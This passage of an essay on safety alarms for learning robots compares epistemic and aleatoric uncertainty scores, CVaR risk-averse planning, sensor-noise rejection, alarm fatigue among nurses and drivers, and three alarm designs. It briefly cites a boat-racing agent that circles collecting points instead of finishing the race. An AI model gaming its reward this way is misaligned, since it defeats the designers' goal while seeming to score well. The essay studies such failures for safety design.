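Hadfield-Menell and colleagues support the link between novelty and distrust by assuming that designers choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the designer's choice between them gives no evidence about how the agent should treat lava. If the training maps contain dice, however, a reward that handles dice badly will produce bad behaviour there, and the designer can correct the reward.

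This assumes that somebody watches the training and notices when the reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which the agent circled in one place collecting points instead of finishing the race. The reward was wrong in familiar states, so a novelty alarm would not have gone off. An alarm for randomness would not have helped either, because a wrong reward can be perfectly predictable.

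### A familiar state with an unseen disaster

Suppose each visit to a door has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the robot and is otherwise harmless. The chance that 1,000 training visits all go well is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the designer has probably seen no disaster to take into account. The designer would need about 30,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The epistemic score does not reveal the problem. If the agent initially treats every disaster rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 1,000 harmless visits reduce the mutual information to about 0.0006 bits, slightly less than for the familiar coin. But even if the disaster rate were 0.3%, all 1,000 visits would be harmless about one time in twenty. Mutual information is low because one more visit would teach the agent little on average, and this measure does not depend on how bad the rare outcome would be.

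Small risks also add up. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models an agent that can consult a mentor. It multiplies the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance. By this calculation, a robot that uses this door 10,000 times has only a 37% chance of surviving.

The example shows that a designer cannot always take familiar randomness into account, but it does not support an alarm that fires on randomness. The door had the same harmless outcome every time in training, so its aleatoric score is about 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit for the fair coin. An alarm based on total uncertainty would fire at the harmless coin but not at the door.

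### Known gambles that are too dangerous

A robot may also estimate the odds correctly and still take a risk that it shouldn't. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes. Another usually takes 5 minutes, but on 1 trip in 100 the robot gets stuck and takes 200. The second route averages about 7 minutes, so a robot that minimizes its average time will choose it. Because the route is familiar, a novelty alarm will not go off.

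One reply is that this robot needs risk-averse planning, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, and not a different alarm. A common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, define it as the average of the worst outcomes:

CVaR at level α = average loss in the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes

With α = 0.95, the worst 5% of trips on the second route consist of the 1% where the robot gets stuck and another 4% that take 5 minutes. Their average is 44 minutes. The first route's CVaR is 10 minutes, so the robot takes that one. (EVORA's cautious driving on familiar ground uses the same idea.)

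The reply is convincing when the odds are known and the reward is right. The planner can then compare routes and choose a safer one, whereas with an alarm the operator would have to answer the same question on every trip.

Planning for the worst outcomes still requires data about them. At α = 0.999, only one of 1,000 recorded trips falls in the worst share. Pérez Mendoza and Godin therefore fit a curve to all losses above a lower threshold and use it to estimate the extreme ones. They tested this in a simulation where networks learned to limit financial losses by trading. Networks trained with these estimates lost less in extreme scenarios than those trained only on the recorded worst cases. The method would not help with the door, because 1,000 harmless visits contain no losses to extrapolate from.

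*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to both kinds of uncertainty. Its agent keeps a range of beliefs about how the world works, and guards against both bad luck and the world being worse than expected. Such an agent may still need a novelty alarm, because its planner relies on the designed reward. If the reward for crossing lava is arbitrary, the planner may assign a high value to even the worst crossing.

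### New noise on a familiar sensor

Randomness can be new to the agent. If a camera that was clear throughout training starts to produce static, the policy may react unpredictably. The case for ignoring randomness covers only familiar randomness, so an alarm should fire in this case.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to decide which sensors an agent should ignore. When new readings cause unusually large Bayesian surprise about the world model's hidden state, the method looks for a subset of sensors that produces less surprise and chooses the action from those readings alone. Missing sensors would normally cause surprise too, so the researchers randomly switch sensors off during training.

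Tests of the method used CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots pursue goals among hazards. The faults included random pixels, glare, blocked views and delayed images. In CARLA, as many as five sensors failed at once, and the agent generally scored higher than agents without the method. At least one sensor was always free of faults, so these tests do not cover a fault that affects every sensor.

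For an agent with a single sensor, the method measures how badly the world model reconstructs the current image without using its history. It rejects the image if the error is more than five standard deviations above the average in normal conditions. The agent then acts on the world model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. These predictions gradually become less accurate, so the researchers suggest a cautious response such as pulling over. On a four-lane road in CARLA, this method scored highest for every type of noise they tested. In a separate test with a video-generation model, rejecting corrupted frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

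A single threshold has the same weakness here as in the earlier example of the quiet and noisy rooms. If the robot spent half its time in each room, normal errors in the noisy room would raise the threshold so high that the method would not flag the same static in the quiet room.

Rejecting a sensor because its readings are surprising can also hide danger. Suppose a robot's camera shows lava, but its laser scanner detects only flat ground. Rejecting the camera may then give the lowest surprise, and the robot would discard its only evidence of the lava. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot know which parts of an observation are noise and which matter. A robot that rejects a sensor should therefore also raise an alarm.

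### How people respond to false alarms

Hospitals provide strong evidence that false alarms cause trouble. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care. There were 2,558,760 alarms, and nurse scientists found that 88.8% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false, according to Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off. US health authorities have attributed deaths to the resulting alarm fatigue.

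The evidence from driving is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, but also studies in which compliance hardly changed. In its own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. Engineers would therefore have to measure how many false alarms their operators tolerate. Even if operators tolerate every false alarm, each one that stops a robot wastes time.

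### When the unfamiliar is harmless

The same evidence is a problem for alarms that respond only to novelty. Römer and colleagues point out that a pure novelty detector fires even when the policy can generalize to the new situation. If one unfamiliar state in twenty were dangerous, even a detector that recognized novelty perfectly would raise 95% of its alarms in harmless states, a higher share of false alarms than in the intensive-care study.

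These alarms are still correct about novelty, but an operator who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop checking.

A robot can raise fewer alarms by reusing the operator's answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as good in similar ones. Under that assumption, a robot that has asked about one gravel path would not need to ask about the next. This is safe only if the robot's measure of similarity reflects the danger. If cooled lava and a thin crust over molten lava look alike to the robot, permission to cross the first could lead it onto the second.

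### Three designs

A designer could use an epistemic score alone, respond differently to each kind of uncertainty, or raise an alarm only when the scores for both kinds are high. The table assumes a frozen model with ideal scores.

| Situation | Epistemic score only | Separate responses | Alarm only if both are high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fair coin | Silent | Acts cautiously, does not ask for help | Silent |
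| New coin of unknown bias | Fires | Asks for help and acts cautiously | Fires |
| New state with one fixed outcome | Fires | Asks for help | Silent |
| Familiar coin swapped for a loaded one | Silent | Acts cautiously, does not ask for help | Silent |

A designer who uses only an epistemic score accepts false alarms in harmless new states and leaves gambles with known odds to the planner. None of the designs detects the swapped coin, because detecting it requires a separate test on a run of outcomes. Caution might limit the damage from the swap, but the robot would still be using the old odds.

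Requiring both scores to be high avoids many false alarms, but the alarm can then miss dangers in new states that are not random, such as the lava. FIPER's combined rule has a similar weakness, and Römer and colleagues suggest sounding the alarm when either score is high if failures could endanger people.

Separate responses avoid this problem, but they cause some unnecessary caution and retain the false alarms of the epistemic score. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested a partial version in CARLA. A car had to cross junctions without traffic lights, where the road might be familiar but approaching traffic hidden from view. During training, it received advice from an expert program when either kind of uncertainty was high. In fairly dense traffic, this raised the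 success rate from 67% to 74%.

After training, when the expert was no longer available, the researchers added a rule that slowed the car to a stop when its aleatoric score exceeded the 90th percentile of scores on validation steps. The success rate rose to 76%, but results varied by about five percentage points between runs, so the gain could be due to chance. In a version with a different epistemic score, the success rate with this rule was 71%, below the 73% that the best setting had reached without it.

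If conditions stayed like those in validation, a score would exceed such a threshold on about a tenth of all steps. At ten steps a second, that is about 3,600 times an hour. No operator could answer that many calls, but a car can slow down often without bothering anyone. This is a good reason to give the two scores different responses.

The aleatoric score that Abouelazm and colleagues use also suits this purpose better than entropy. It measures how widely the reward varies among the worse outcomes of the chosen action. A coin toss that doesn't affect the reward therefore scores zero and doesn't make the car slow down.

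People who might have to answer such alarms also distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians what a drug-prescribing AI system should show them when it passes on a case.

| Preferred response | Several treatments are equally well supported | The AI has seen few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Show the competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
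| Make no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Preferences shifted clearly, though no majority wanted the AI to withhold its recommendation in unfamiliar cases. Most respondents came from one university hospital system.

In both cases, a clinician was already reviewing the decision. Familiar ambiguity can be a good reason to involve a person if it comes from disagreement about what people want. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend human review of texts that are familiar but open to several readings, even when the classifier is confident, because people may disagree about the right label. A designer who treats all aleatoric uncertainty as chance, like the roll of a die, could therefore miss cases where people disagree about the reward itself.

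Responding differently to unfamiliarity and randomness also depends on classifying the uncertainty correctly. If the model classifies uncertainty about unfamiliar lava as noise, the robot will not ask for help and may cross the lava slowly.
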